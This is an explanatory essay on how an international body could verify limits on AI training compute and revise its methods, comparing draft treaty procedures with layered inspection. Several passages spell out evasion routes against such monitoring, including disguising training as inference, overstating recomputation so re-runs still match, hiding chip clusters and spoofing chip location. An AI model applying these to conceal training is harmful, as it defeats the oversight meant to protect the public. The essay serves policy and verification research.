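# Whether AI verification needs faster method revision than any arms control precedent allows

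## What an AI verification body would check, and what it might need to change

In arms control, verification means checking whether the parties to an agreement keep it. Inspectors count missiles, measure nuclear material and take samples at chemical plants, and governments add findings from their own satellites and intelligence services. A *verification method* is any procedure, instrument or measurement used for this. The best-known verification body is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, whose inspectors check that states do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons.

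Researchers have proposed similar checks for artificial intelligence, but no international agreement yet limits its development. The United States and China reached an understanding in November 2026 that humans should take part in major military decisions involving AI, but according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. Every claim about how an AI verification body would work is therefore a projection. Chips, training techniques and algorithms change within a few years, so a method that works when two governments sign a treaty might soon fail and need replacing.

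The example from here on is an imagined agreement between the United States and China that neither will train an AI model with more than a set amount of computation or, in a weaker version, that each will declare such training runs to the other. Training is the stage at which computers adjust a model's internal numbers to fit large amounts of data. The computation used is usually measured in FLOP, the total number of arithmetic operations, and a *FLOP threshold* is the total above which a duty or ban applies. The European Union's AI Act attaches extra duties at 10²⁵ FLOP. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that wants to stop the development of superhuman AI, suggests a ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP, with monitoring from 10²², in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*.

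An Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second at the precision typical of training, and a well-run job might achieve 40 per cent of that. At this rate, 10²⁴ FLOP takes about 700,000 chip-hours, which is 1,000 chips for a month or 10,000 chips for three days. Analysts convert other chips into *H100-equivalents* to add up the capacity of different kinds of chip.

### Why inspectors would count chips

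An agreement could limit data or algorithms instead of computation, but both are easy to copy and hide. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, gives the usual case for monitoring computation: large training runs need buildings and electricity that outsiders can detect, governments can deny chips to a buyer, and operations can be counted. The supply chain is also narrow. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, note that only ASML in the Netherlands makes the lithography machines for the most advanced chips, TSMC in Taiwan fabricates almost all advanced logic, and three firms produce the high-bandwidth memory. Inspectors at a handful of factories could track most new AI chips from the start, although in the US-China case they would also have to monitor China's own chip plants.

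Finding data centres from outside is harder. Koopmanschap and Barten report that satellites reliably detect sites above 10 megawatts, or about 10,000 H100-equivalents, but might miss smaller ones. A site with 1,000 chips would draw roughly a tenth of that power, and by the arithmetic above it could complete a run of 10²⁴ FLOP in a month. Koopmanschap and Barten also cite a count by Epoch AI, a research organisation that catalogues AI hardware, which identified the buildings that house 15 per cent of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips but traced 15.7 million chips, about 78 per cent, to the companies that own them. Epoch AI looked only for large sites, so a determined search could find more than 15 per cent. Still, the difference between the two figures helps to explain why Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, prefer tracking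 chips through the supply chain to searching for secret buildings.

Inspectors cannot tell what a chip is computing from its location. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative notes that even an inspector in the same room as a computer learns essentially nothing about its computations without special tools.

### The main methods and how ready they are

Counting chips is the easy part of verification. A *chip inventory* lists each AI chip with its owner and location. In a *site inspection*, inspectors check that list by visiting data centres, where they count the chips, look for tampering and install cameras that would record any chip leaving. Scher and Thiergart think this could begin immediately. Ansari, who rates 20 mechanisms by technical readiness, also puts physical inspection in the highest class, but notes that it takes a lot of labour and cannot monitor a site continuously.

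*Interviews and whistleblower programmes* need no new technology either. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, consider whistleblower programmes ready to implement but are much less sure how well they would work, since that depends on how many people take part in a violation and how loyal those people are.

Verifying what the chips compute is the hard part. In the usual proposal, each data centre keeps *workload records*, which are logs of what its chips did and periodic snapshots of any model in training. Inspectors choose some entries and *re-run* them on computers that both sides trust to check that the results match. They then add up the chip-hours that the records account for. A data centre with 10,000 H100s has 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month, and inspectors must account for a little over 90 per cent of them to rule out a secret 10²⁴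 FLOP training run. If the ceiling were 10²⁵ FLOP, a secret run would need nearly all of the month's chip-hours, so inspectors could tolerate many more gaps in the records.

No technical means of verifying a training run exists yet, so rules based on training compute rely on self-reporting, according to Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang. One candidate is the zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method of showing that a statement is true without revealing anything else, but it is impractical at frontier scale, according to recent analyses they cite. Re-running the computation avoids that problem but requires shared computers, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order". *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* proposes a way around part of this difficulty, using devices on the network cables and repeated cross-checks so that neither side has to trust the other's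 digital equipment.

Physical traces could expose a false record. Ansari cites software that identified AI training with 95 per cent accuracy from signs such as power use and network traffic. The data centres were cooperative, however, and no one has systematically tested the software against an operator who disguises the work. Newer experiments do address disguise. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) reports measurements of the electric current of an Nvidia H200 as it ran various jobs, including training hidden inside the declared work of answering users' requests. That is a laboratory result on one chip, and a treaty would need the method to work on thousands at a time. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) uses a cluster's data traffic and does not cover undeclared chips.

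The remaining method is the *on-chip mechanism*, hardware or firmware in or beside a chip that reports or limits the chip's use. Location reporting is the closest to ready. The chip answers signals from servers at known locations, and because no signal travels faster than light, the delay shows the farthest the chip could be from each server. Nvidia already has a tool that reports chips' identity and location. It covers more than 100,000 chips, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*, or roughly one for every 200 in Epoch AI's count. How well such tools would work as a legal requirement is disputed. The American semiconductor industry association called the location rules in a pending US bill untested and potentially unworkable, but a congressman who sponsors the bill says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company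 could comply. Nvidia has not confirmed his account, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus chips* (2026).

All of this concerns smugglers, but a government is a stronger opponent. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of Scher and Thiergart's work warns that a well-resourced attacker could extract the secret key a chip uses to identify itself and then fake the chip's location. Chips that count their own operations in a tamper-resistant way are further off. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years to develop them, and another four years before enough of the world's chips could do this.

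Estimates of overall readiness differ largely because they assume different levels of access, and less because of the underlying facts. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues judge that states could not verify rules on data-centre computation today but could after five years of serious effort. They assume that armies and intelligence services will use AI for secret work and will not let foreigners inspect it. Scher and Thiergart think many agreements are feasible even at short notice. They assume strong political will, and argue that states can often make up for missing technology by giving inspectors more access. At the extreme, as Koopmanschap and Barten observe, inspectors can have a data centre switched off and confirm that it stays off, which requires no research but does require a very willing host. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih,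 Song and colleagues, 2026), the newest study, written by a partly Chinese group, gives no date and says that the mechanisms vary in maturity and need more research and testing.

### Who would decide on a change

International verification bodies share a common structure. All member states meet in a conference, typically once a year. A smaller *council* of member states, such as the IAEA's 35-member Board of Governors, meets more often and supervises the work. The *secretariat* is the permanent staff, including the inspectors, and is led by a director general. The inspectors report their findings, and the council decides how to interpret them.

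Two governments might not need a secretariat. New START, the 2010 treaty between the United States and Russia on long-range nuclear weapons, had a joint commission but no secretariat, and each side sent its own inspectors. The US-China example assumes a secretariat because without one, only the two states could decide on changes.

How hard a rule is to change depends a good deal on where it is written. To amend a treaty, states negotiate new text and each then ratifies it, which in the United States normally requires a two-thirds vote in the Senate. Technical details are often in an annex, which many treaties make easier to amend. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, for instance, if the Executive Council recommends a technical change to an annex, the change is approved unless a party objects within 90 days. A director general can usually rewrite the secretariat's internal procedures, such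 as its inspection manuals, without asking each state.

A revision can change a parameter, a technique or an access right. A *parameter* is a number or definition, such as the FLOP threshold or the list of chips that count as AI chips. MIRI expects that states will have to adjust that list as algorithms improve and weaker processors become useful. The nuclear counterpart is the IAEA's "significant quantity", roughly the amount of material at which the agency can no longer rule out that a state could make a bomb. For plutonium, it is 8 kilograms.

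A *technique* is a way of measuring. An AI verification body might stop sorting workloads by their power use and instead tap networks and re-run workloads. The IAEA adopted a new technique in the 1990s called environmental sampling, in which inspectors wipe surfaces with a cloth and laboratories test it for traces of uranium and plutonium.

An *access right* defines what inspectors may see and where they may go. An AI body that at first visits only sites with more than 10,000 chips might later ask to visit sites with 1,000, or to inspect the code. The nuclear example is the Additional Protocol, a voluntary agreement based on a 1997 model. It gives the IAEA more information and lets its inspectors into more places than a standard safeguards agreement does.

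In practice the categories overlap. Wiping a surface is a technique, but the inspector needs a right to enter the room. If wider access can make up for missing technology, a body whose techniques fail may end up asking for more access, the area where states have the most secrets to protect. The kind of change also doesn't determine the legal process for making it. The 8-kilogram figure is in the IAEA's working definitions, while the EU wrote its 10²⁵ figure into law. That law allows for updates, but Ansari notes that it contains no formula for making them automatically.

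### Useful life and revision time

The *useful life* of a method is the time until it can no longer detect, with acceptable confidence, the violation it was built to detect. It can end even if the instrument works as well as ever. For example, a satellite that can find 10-megawatt sites will no longer catch the violation if a forbidden model comes to need only one megawatt. Koopmanschap and Barten use a related term, "enforcement breaking point", for the threshold at which a policy stops working. Useful life adds the date when technology reaches that threshold.

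*Revision time* runs from recognising that a method falls short to using its replacement in the states that matter. In the example these are the United States and China, and perhaps any third country with enough chips for a violation. Four dates divide it up:

1. The body or its members recognise the gap.
2. The competent organ decides on the change.
3. The change becomes legally usable, because states have ratified it, a deadline has passed or the director general has signed it.
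4. Inspectors apply it in the states that matter.

The intervals between the four dates can be very unequal. A new sampling plan might reach all four within months. A new on-chip meter might be legal on the day the council votes, but it might then take years for factories to build it and for owners to replace their old chips.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that each method lasts three years and each revision takes five. If the body starts a revision only when a method fails, it has no working method for five years out of every eight. If it foresees the failure and starts the revision on the day it begins using the method, it still has none for two years out of every five. When revision takes longer than a method lasts, early warning shortens the gap, but the body can close it only by starting work on a replacement before the current method is in use. When methods last longer than revision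 takes, the body can avoid a gap by starting each revision early enough.

The question is whether AI verification methods would become obsolete faster than states and their inspectorates could revise them, and whether this would be true of parameters, techniques or access rights. The answer affects who should decide on revisions. A secretariat with wide powers could greatly shorten the time between recognising a gap and gaining the legal right to close it, but it could do little to shorten the years that chip factories and data-centre owners would then need to make the changes.

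## The case for letting the secretariat change methods at once

Some treaty drafts would let the secretariat change, on its own authority, the few rules that AI research might make obsolete first. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* has the most detailed procedure. It appeared in September 2025 on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book in which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that superintelligent AI built with anything like present techniques would kill everyone. Two months later, MIRI published a revised version with a commentary on each article. The September drafters say they are not well versed in international law and call their numbers guesses, and MIRI accepts that the political will for such an agreement does not exist yet.

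### Why a month might matter

Once states have written a limit down, anyone who wants to evade it knows what to design around. The September draft requires owners to put every cluster of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s in a declared site, where inspectors can monitor it. Because the draft measures a cluster only by how fast its chips calculate, owners could keep clusters of slower chips with a lot of memory outside declared sites, and these might be useful for training one model across several sites. MIRI closed this gap in November by also counting memory, with a limit of 1,280 gigabytes, the amount in 16 H100s. The drafters could fix their definition in two months because no state had signed it.

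The definition of AI has the same weakness. If a treaty covered only machine learning, MIRI argues, researchers might turn to an approach the wording didn't cover. States could also design around a verification technique. MIRI suggests, among other measures, linking chips with slow cables, because training in 2025 needed much faster connections than answering users' requests did. A state that learned to train over slow connections would defeat this check, which is one reason both drafts would also ban such research.

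MIRI thinks the secretariat often could not repair the damage from evasion afterwards. Nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before it is trained, so the first evidence that a threshold is too high may be a dangerous model that already exists. A limit on training would not stop people using that model, so inspectors would have to monitor its use, which MIRI expects to be harder and more invasive. If the developer has published the model's weights, the internal numbers that determine its behaviour, nobody can recall the copies. MIRI counted between 50 and 100 models trained above 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025. Its agreement does not try to stop people using the ones already released, and only limits further training of them to 10²³ FLOP.

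The damage could also spread, because a model able to do AI research might find ways to train its successors with less computation, and then every compute threshold would be too high. Meanwhile, more owners would hold more chips, and governments might have built secret data centres. An overly strict limit causes some delay and some lost benefits, but the council can lift it. On this argument, staff who are unsure should tighten the limit first and let states review the decision afterwards.

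How far this justifies an emergency power depends on how likely a single missed training run is to do lasting harm. MIRI considers even a 10 per cent chance of human extinction reason enough for a halt that might last decades, and anyone who agrees will readily accept a month of unnecessary restriction. Someone who expects danger to build up over many models, with visible warnings, has less reason to hurry. The argument also supports setting the limit well below the danger from the start, because a larger buffer gives a council more time to decide. MIRI does this too, choosing a ceiling slightly below the computation used for models near the state of the art in August 2025, partly as a buffer against better algorithms.

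Part of the irreversible advance may also have happened already. MIRI wrote that, as of August 2025, existing models did not obviously seem capable enough to bring superintelligence much closer just by being used. Models have improved a great deal since. If that judgement no longer holds, a quick change to a training threshold would come too late for the models that now exist, and the secretariat would also need the power to act quickly on how owners use their chips.

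The secretariat's staff would also be better placed than other states to notice when a threshold needs to change. Under the September draft, a state must report any training run above 10²² FLOP before it starts, supply the code and an estimate of the computation, and give staff supervised access to the data. The staff can ask for copies of the model during training and run their own tests, partly to learn whether the thresholds need to change. Other states might receive only a summary of the results. If two developers reached the same test scores a year apart and the second used a third of the computation, the staff would see both figures, but a diplomat on the council might not see either. Such gains may also come suddenly rather than as a gradual trend. MIRI cites an estimate that one new design, the transformer, was equal to about two years of ordinary progress.

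Still, others besides the staff could see it. The developer would know first, and its government could find out. MIRI's version also requires the staff to pass everything they learn, unfiltered, to the US and Chinese governments. In the US-China example, both governments would then have the same evidence as the staff, and the reason for letting the staff act would be that the governments take too long to agree. The staff and both governments might all miss progress in a laboratory that had declared nothing.

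### The September draft, step by step

The draft in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* would create an International Superintelligence Agency. Each party would have one vote in the agency's conference. A 15-member council would appoint the director general. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council would sit on it, and the conference would elect the other ten members.

In most cases the director general proposes a change to a definition or an inspection procedure, and the council approves it by majority. A faster route exists for changes to the FLOP thresholds, the size of the chip clusters that inspectors monitor, and the limits of restricted research. Suppose tests on 1 March show that a model trained with 5 × 10²³ FLOP can do things the staff had expected only from models trained with far more than 10²⁴ FLOP.

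1. The director general decides that waiting would pose a security risk and lowers the ceiling to 10²³ FLOP. The change applies immediately.
2. It stays in force for 30 days. In that time the director general tries to win the agreement of the whole council.
3. If the council has not reached consensus after 24 hours, it votes. A majority of the members present and voting is enough.
4. If the council rejects the change, or has not approved it when the 30 days are over, the old ceiling returns.

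The quorum is two-thirds of the council, or ten members, so six votes could be enough to confirm a new ceiling for every party. The permanent members have no veto, so in the US-China example both countries could vote against a change and still have to obey it. The draft does not specify whether the director general may reissue a change that has lapsed. It also does not limit emergency changes to stricter rules, although irreversibility is an argument only for tightening rules quickly.

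At the speeds given earlier, a site with 10,000 H100s could complete about ten runs of 10²⁴ FLOP in 30 days, and more than 100 before a yearly conference met. But the agency could stop such runs without a new threshold. It reviews every run above 10²² FLOP in advance, and if its monitoring reveals worrying abilities, it can pause one run or a whole class of runs until it considers them safe. The draft sets no time limit for a pause and requires no council vote. A new threshold would mainly add certainty, because it would bind everyone without a case-by-case review. The director general could also lower the 10²² line to cover small runs that nobody currently has to report.

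Verification techniques are not on the emergency list, so the director general would need the council's approval to replace power measurements with re-running, for example. However, if the agency judges that its methods cannot show that chips are free of banned work, the draft requires the owners to switch the chips off, and inspectors or approved devices must confirm that they stay off. A similar rule halts production at chip factories that the agency cannot track.

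Under this fallback, the chips would be switched off if a method's useful life ended before a replacement was ready. In the earlier example of three-year methods and five-year revisions, they could be off for five years out of every eight. Declared sites would present little risk during that time, but the slow revision would cost their owners money. The fallback works only if the staff realise that a method has failed, and it does not cover chips they have not found.

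Other changes take longer. The exact definition of an AI chip, the list of chipmaking equipment and the methods for monitoring factories would be in annexes, which the conference revises on the council's recommendation. The conference can hold special sessions but is required to meet only once a year, so updates to a list that new products could quickly outdate might have to wait. The council can also approve changes to technical definitions, but the draft does not specify which procedure applies to definitions in an annex. Amending the main text requires a third of the parties to support considering the proposal and every party to then accept it. If the council recommends the amendment, it passes unless a party rejects it within 90 days.

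### Two governments, or a yearly conference

MIRI's proposal keeps the emergency list and the 30 days but changes who decides. Its council starts with two members, the United States and China, and both must approve an emergency change for it to last beyond the 30 days. MIRI argues that an agreement is most responsive and flexible when few parties have to agree to modify it. The staff, called the Coalition Technical Body, may also make ordinary changes to definitions and verification methods unless one of the two governments vetoes them. The two governments can also amend the main text by themselves. Other parties may send recommendations, which the council may ignore.

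This would be faster than the September procedure when Washington and Beijing agreed, but slower when they disagreed. If the staff lowered the ceiling and only China objected, a 15-member council could keep the new ceiling by majority vote, while MIRI's council would have to let it lapse. MIRI values the consensus requirement as protection against short-term pressure to relax the rules, but it also lets one government block a stricter rule. China might not even have to wait 30 days, because each council member has a general veto over the staff's decisions, and the text leaves unclear whether a member could use it against an emergency change on the first day.

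An earlier draft treaty, Miotti's *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), leaves the decision with states, at least at first. It would ban AI systems above 10²⁴ FLOP and regulate those from 10²¹. The parties would meet at least once a year to review the ban's threshold, which Miotti expects to fall as algorithms improve. The articles on these reviews contain no voting rule. The draft doesn't create a secretariat, but it commits the parties to negotiating an agency that would take over adjusting both thresholds. It doesn't specify whether the agency's staff or its member states would make the adjustments.

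Miotti does provide for speed at the national level. Each state would have to develop and test a plan for stopping a dangerous training run before or immediately after it crosses the threshold. The plan would help a government enforce the current threshold quickly, but it would not correct a threshold that was out of date.

A review of such proposals suggests that a year is too long. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, found that proposed thresholds for regulation ranged from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ FLOP, a factor of 10,000, and that the proposals' backers expect to revise them periodically. They cite Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, who have studied compute thresholds and would revise them as often as "every couple of months". A council able to vote within a day could keep that pace even if the director general had no emergency power, but a yearly conference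 could not. Emergency power would also save the time needed to convene and persuade the council, which might be days or weeks.

Scholefield and colleagues also point to legislation that lets officials revise thresholds. The EU's AI Act gives this power to the EU AI Office, a Biden executive order gave it to the US Secretary of Commerce, and a California bill that the governor vetoed would have given it to a state agency. These are precedents for treating a compute threshold as a technical detail. But each of these bodies belongs to a single political system, whose legislators or leaders can overrule it, while an international director general would be changing the threshold for two rivals at once.

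### What the staff could change

The three drafts divide the decisions as follows.

| Change | September 2025 draft | November 2025 version | 2023 draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLOP thresholds | Director general at once, for 30 days; then a council majority | Director general at once, for 30 days; then both the US and China | States review yearly; later, a new agency |
| Size of monitored clusters | Same | Same | No fixed size; states report large concentrations of chips |
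| Limits of restricted research | Same | Same | No research ban |
| Verification techniques | Secretariat proposes, council majority approves | Staff, unless the US or China vetoes | Left to later negotiation |
| Inspection of a suspected secret site | Council majority | Both the US and China | Left to later negotiation |
| Main text | All parties | The US and China | States |

The emergency power formally covers parameters and the limits of research, while states or their council control access to suspected sites. But changing a parameter can also change who has to admit inspectors. According to MIRI's commentary, the limit for clusters might have to fall from 16 H100-equivalents to 8. If the director general made that change, the owner of a 10-chip cluster would have to place it in a declared site and accept continuous monitoring, even though no state had voted for the wider access.

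Owners would also need time to comply. Both drafts give states 120 days at the start of the treaty to find their clusters, list them and move them to declared sites, but neither sets a separate deadline for clusters that a later change brings in. If owners of those clusters needed close to 120 days, the emergency change would lapse, or the council would have to confirm it, well before they had finished moving their chips.

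### Power over a state's industry

An official who can lower a threshold overnight can also stop a company's next model. The burden would fall mainly on the few countries that train large models, and under the September draft most of the council could come from countries that train none. Even a temporary limit could disrupt a company that had already built a data centre for a larger run. The power to switch chips off is even blunter. A site with 10,000 H100s contains chips worth more than $300 million, at MIRI's 2025 price of about $500,000 for 16. Some governments would also object to any new duty they had not accepted, however small. MIRI itself warns that "overzealous actors" could impose misguided restrictions with little or no public benefit.

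The drafters reply that the director general acts first but does not make the final decision. The emergency power covers only three subjects and requires a security risk, although the director general judges whether one exists. Each change expires unless the council approves it. In the September draft, two-thirds of the council can dismiss the director general. The same majority can exempt activities such as medical technology and self-driving vehicles from the training limits if the director general considers them safe. A state can also appeal to the council if the agency takes too long to review a training run. MIRI adds the US and Chinese vetoes and requires inspectors from both countries to give written approval for each run above 10²² FLOP.

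These safeguards meet much of the objection to emergency thresholds. They do less to meet objections to pauses and chip shutdowns, which could cost an industry more and aren't limited to 30 days. Under the September draft, a government that thought the staff had made a mistake would need a majority of the council to overrule them. Withdrawing from the treaty would hardly help, because a state must give 12 months' notice and surrender or disable its large chip clusters.

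MIRI's veto would protect the United States and China from such mistakes, but it would also protect either country if that country were exploiting a gap. A government that had learned to train AI models over slow cables could veto the new technique designed to catch it. It could also try to veto an order to switch off its chips. The staff could still act at once, but they would need that government's consent to keep a new rule in force for more than 30 days.

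## The case that inspection and existing procedures can keep up

The case for existing procedures is that a verification system can keep working when one of its methods fails, so ordinary council decisions would usually be fast enough. Inspectors would watch things that change slowly, such as chip factories, and use several independent methods, which would seldom fail together. States would also grant broad access at the start, so that inspectors could replace a failed technique without a new agreement. Most of the material for this case comes from Scher and Thiergart and from Baker and colleagues, although neither study is about who should control revisions. The treaty drafts, by contrast, would let staff act overnight because one missed training run might do lasting harm.

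### Factories, buildings and people

A developer can change a training algorithm in a day, but building an advanced chip factory takes much longer. Fewer than 20 factories make the leading AI chips, according to Scher and Thiergart. They think tracking critical parts of the supply chain, such as lithography machines, could probably prevent secret production for years. A camera that records chips leaving a factory works equally well whatever algorithm later runs on them. Chips also have fewer uses than electricity or water, as Baker and colleagues point out, so inspectors can track them with less prying into unrelated business.

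Buildings and power supplies also change slowly, but Scher and Thiergart would not rely on them, partly because a worrying site can look ordinary. A cluster of 5,000 H100s draws about 6 megawatts, as much as 5,500 American homes, and a government could spread a training run over several such clusters. More than 80 per cent of data-centre power goes to work other than AI, so inspectors who searched buildings would mostly visit irrelevant ones, including some that run classified government networks. Scher and Thiergart would still monitor data-centre construction as a supplement.

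Another problem with monitoring power is that the computers in a building can improve while the building stays the same. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that chips do about 1.6 times as much work per watt each year. At that rate, a site with a fixed power supply could do about ten times as much computation after five years, and satellite monitoring for large power supplies would miss the increase. A chip register would stay useful for longer, although someone would have to keep updating which chips it covers.

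AI developers' staff are harder to replace than their code, at least for now, and any of them might talk to inspectors. OpenAI named 287 contributors to GPT-4, not counting Microsoft's staff, and Google named 1,254 for Gemini. Baker and colleagues expect that automation could shrink these teams, leaving inspectors with fewer people to interview, but they think some managers, builders and maintenance workers would probably remain.

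### Six layers as insurance

Baker and colleagues divide verification into four questions:

1. Did the declared jobs run as the owner declared them?
2. Did those jobs comply with the rules?
3. Did the known chips do anything else?
4. Does anyone have hidden chips?

They describe six layers, each a set of similar methods that can answer all four. Three are technical: security features inside the AI chips, devices that record traffic between chips, and sensors that measure things like power, combined with re-running some of the work. The other three are whistleblower programmes, interviews and national intelligence. Each complete layer could in principle verify compliance alone, so each would be a backup for the other five.

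In the earlier example of three-year methods and five-year revisions, inspectors with a single method had no working method for five years out of every eight. If they had six such methods that failed independently, all six would be out of use at once only about 6 per cent of the time. The council could then take months over a new technique, because others would still be working.

Some of the layers fail for different reasons. Engineers typically cannot repair a hardware flaw once a chip has left the factory, and Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. By contrast, interviews need no equipment, and technicians could add recording devices and sensors to existing chips, although precise results might require one for every chip.

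The layers might also protect one another. A government that wanted to defeat the security features in its chips would need to recruit specialists, each of whom might become a whistleblower. One researcher whom Baker and colleagues interviewed estimated that the United States has between 100 and 200 hardware security researchers.

Still, a violator needs to get past only one of the four questions, so, as Baker and colleagues point out, a system is about as strong as its weakest answer. Five good ways of checking declared jobs would not help if inspectors had only one poor way of finding hidden chips. Baker and colleagues also expect that states could get around the technical layers until substantial research has been done, so a treaty signed soon would begin with the three layers that depend on people.

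### What happens when a technique fails

Suppose the US-China agreement sets its ceiling at 10²⁴ FLOP, and inspectors monitor a declared site with 10,000 H100s, using power readings to tell training from answering users' requests. The operator then learns to make training look like answering requests. Scher and Thiergart suggest that this kind of disguise might make training take 20 per cent longer, so a secret run on 1,000 of the chips would take about 36 days instead of 30, a delay that a government determined to cheat would accept.

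The chip inventory would still show that all 10,000 chips were there, but not what they were doing. To check that, inspectors could re-run more of the recorded work. A secret run would use about a tenth of the month's chip-hours, so about a tenth of the records would have to be false. If inspectors re-ran 30 equal-sized entries picked at random, and re-running a false entry always exposed it, they would have a 96 per cent chance of finding at least one false entry. With ten entries, the chance would be 65 per cent.

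Real inspectors would do worse. An operator might be able to fake an entry well enough to pass. It could also declare real jobs but exaggerate how much computation they took. Chips often repeat operations during training to save memory, and in Scher and Thiergart's example a run declared as 10²⁵ FLOP actually uses 1.5 times as much. If the operator claimed that much repetition across the whole site without doing it, a third of the chip-hours would be available for three secret runs a month, and every re-run would still match. Finer power measurements might reveal the gap, unless the operator disguised its power use too.

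Inspectors could instead limit what the chips can do by requiring slow cables, as MIRI suggests. Scher and Thiergart would divide a site into groups of, say, 128 chips and slow only the connections between groups. Inspectors could check the cables in person and with cameras, without seeing the code. Whether this is enough depends on the ceiling. At the speeds used earlier, one group working alone would need about seven and a half months to reach 10²⁴ FLOP and more than six years to reach 10²⁵. For the lower ceiling, inspectors would need much smaller groups or another check on long jobs. The slow connections could carry text to users but might prevent permitted uses involving images or video.

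Inspectors would still have interviews and whistleblowing after the failure, but they would lose their only continuous check on what the chips were doing. They might find false records only after the run had finished and the model existed, which is the outcome MIRI most wants to avoid.

### Replacing a technique with access

The exchanges below, with development times estimated in late 2024, illustrate Scher and Thiergart's claim that access can often make up for missing technology.

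| What inspectors want to know | Technique, and time to develop it | Access that could replace it |
|---|---|---|
| Where the chips are | Secure location reporting, at least 2 years | Counting chips on site and watching them with cameras |
| What the chips are computing | Re-running work on trusted computers, 1 to 5 years | Reading the code |
| Whether developers tested the model they use | Secure computing environments, 1 to 4 years | Watching the tests |

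Access to code might also remain useful for longer than the techniques it replaces. According to Scher and Thiergart, power-based classification and limits on connections are specific to how developers train language models today. If researchers adopted a very different approach, inspectors would probably have to abandon both techniques, but they could still read the code.

In the example, a standing right to read code would let inspectors repair the failed technique in one visit, without a vote. An inspector would confirm from the code that the site was doing permitted work while recording the power readings to use as a new baseline. After that, inspectors would need only the power readings until the pattern changed or the operator made major changes to its software. But an operator that often changed its software would often have to show it to inspectors, who would still need to be sure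 they were seeing the real code.

Existing procedures could deal with suspicious findings similarly. Baker and colleagues describe steps that escalate from a request for clarification to a closer investigation, more intrusive methods and, in an extreme case, a temporary shutdown. The IAEA already responds to some ambiguous findings by rechecking a facility's entire stock of nuclear material, which is slow and expensive but requires no new rule. If an AI treaty included such steps from the start, the council would only have to decide when to take the next one.

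### Whether the layers would fail together

The insurance calculation assumed unrelated failures, but the six layers are related in several respects. Their most serious shared weakness is hidden chips. In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland (2026) wants outside auditors to check how AI companies use computation. He argues that someone could defeat nearly any scheme for slowing AI development by doing the prohibited work on computers that the auditors cannot see.

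None of the technical layers fully avoids this problem. Recording devices and sensors provide information about a chip only if someone has installed them. Chips designed to block forbidden work would help, but Baker and colleagues note that inspectors would first have to find the factories and perhaps the older clusters. Millions of AI chips were already in use before anyone tracked them centrally. If a register of the 20.2 million chips in Epoch AI's figures missed one in 20,000, it would miss about 1,000 chips, enough to complete a 10²⁴ FLOP run in a month if they were all in one place. Gaming hardware would make the task harder still. By Baker and colleagues' figures, about 3,000 high-end gaming cards have the computing power of 1,000 H100s, though a violator would have trouble making them work together efficiently.

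The layers that depend on people also share a weakness. A government could give the work to a small team, vet its members carefully and watch them, which would make whistleblowing, interviews and spying less effective all at once. If the six layers amounted to only two independent ones, inspectors in the earlier calculation would have no working method 39 per cent of the time instead of 6 per cent.

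One reply is that a hidden cluster still needs builders, suppliers and engineers, so the personnel layers could reveal it even if the register was wrong. This reply is more convincing for large violations than for small ones. Baker and colleagues designed their layers for activities that use thousands of chips over several months. Even 2,000 H100s running for two months would perform about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, four times the ceiling in the example. The layers would therefore suit an agreement with a ceiling of 10²⁵ FLOP better than the one MIRI proposes.

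### The access that states resist

Broad access may be the hardest thing to obtain. Scher and Thiergart assume worldwide political will like that in the United States after the attacks of 11 September 2001. They also acknowledge that, in some of the situations where a treaty would be needed, a government might guard its AI code as closely as the location of its nuclear weapons. A state worried that inspectors will leak its secrets could therefore refuse the broad access that is meant to make later revisions unnecessary.

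Supporters of inspection suggest ways to make access easier for states to accept. States could build AI data centres away from military sites. Inspectors who read code could live at the data centre and have limited contact with their own governments. A jointly secured computer could examine the code and release only a yes or a no. More intrusive steps could be reserved for cases of suspicion. However, the jointly secured computer is an immature technology, so it could not help a treaty that had to start soon.

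Harack and colleagues reply differently, because they do not count on generous access. They estimate that states could verify rules on data-centre computation after five years of work. In making that estimate, they allow for military secrecy and assume that developers can train large models across many small data centres with little loss of efficiency, that algorithms may improve rapidly, and that a treaty might cover even the most sensitive uses of AI. One of their schemes would need specialised verification hardware in the data centres and a computing site that both sides had checked. If they are right, states could choose techniques that would survive some of the changes most likely to make others obsolete. However, nobody has built the system they describe, and the five years of work would have to come first.

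Even if a verification technique keeps working, the threshold it checks can become outdated. Inspectors might verify that no training run exceeded 10²⁴ FLOP while better algorithms made smaller runs dangerous. Baker and colleagues think it is probably impossible to prevent violations indefinitely at a fixed amount of computation, and they expect policymakers to update their definitions. Scher and Thiergart also warn that superintelligent AI might find new ways to make advanced chips, in which case monitoring chip factories would no longer be enough.

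The case for inspection is therefore stronger for techniques than for parameters, and parameters are most of what the September draft would let its director general change overnight. Supporters could answer by proposing both the larger buffer discussed earlier and monitoring of small sites from the first day. But that would send inspectors to many more sites at the start, including some that might never have needed inspection.

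## The case for requiring states' consent to each new obligation

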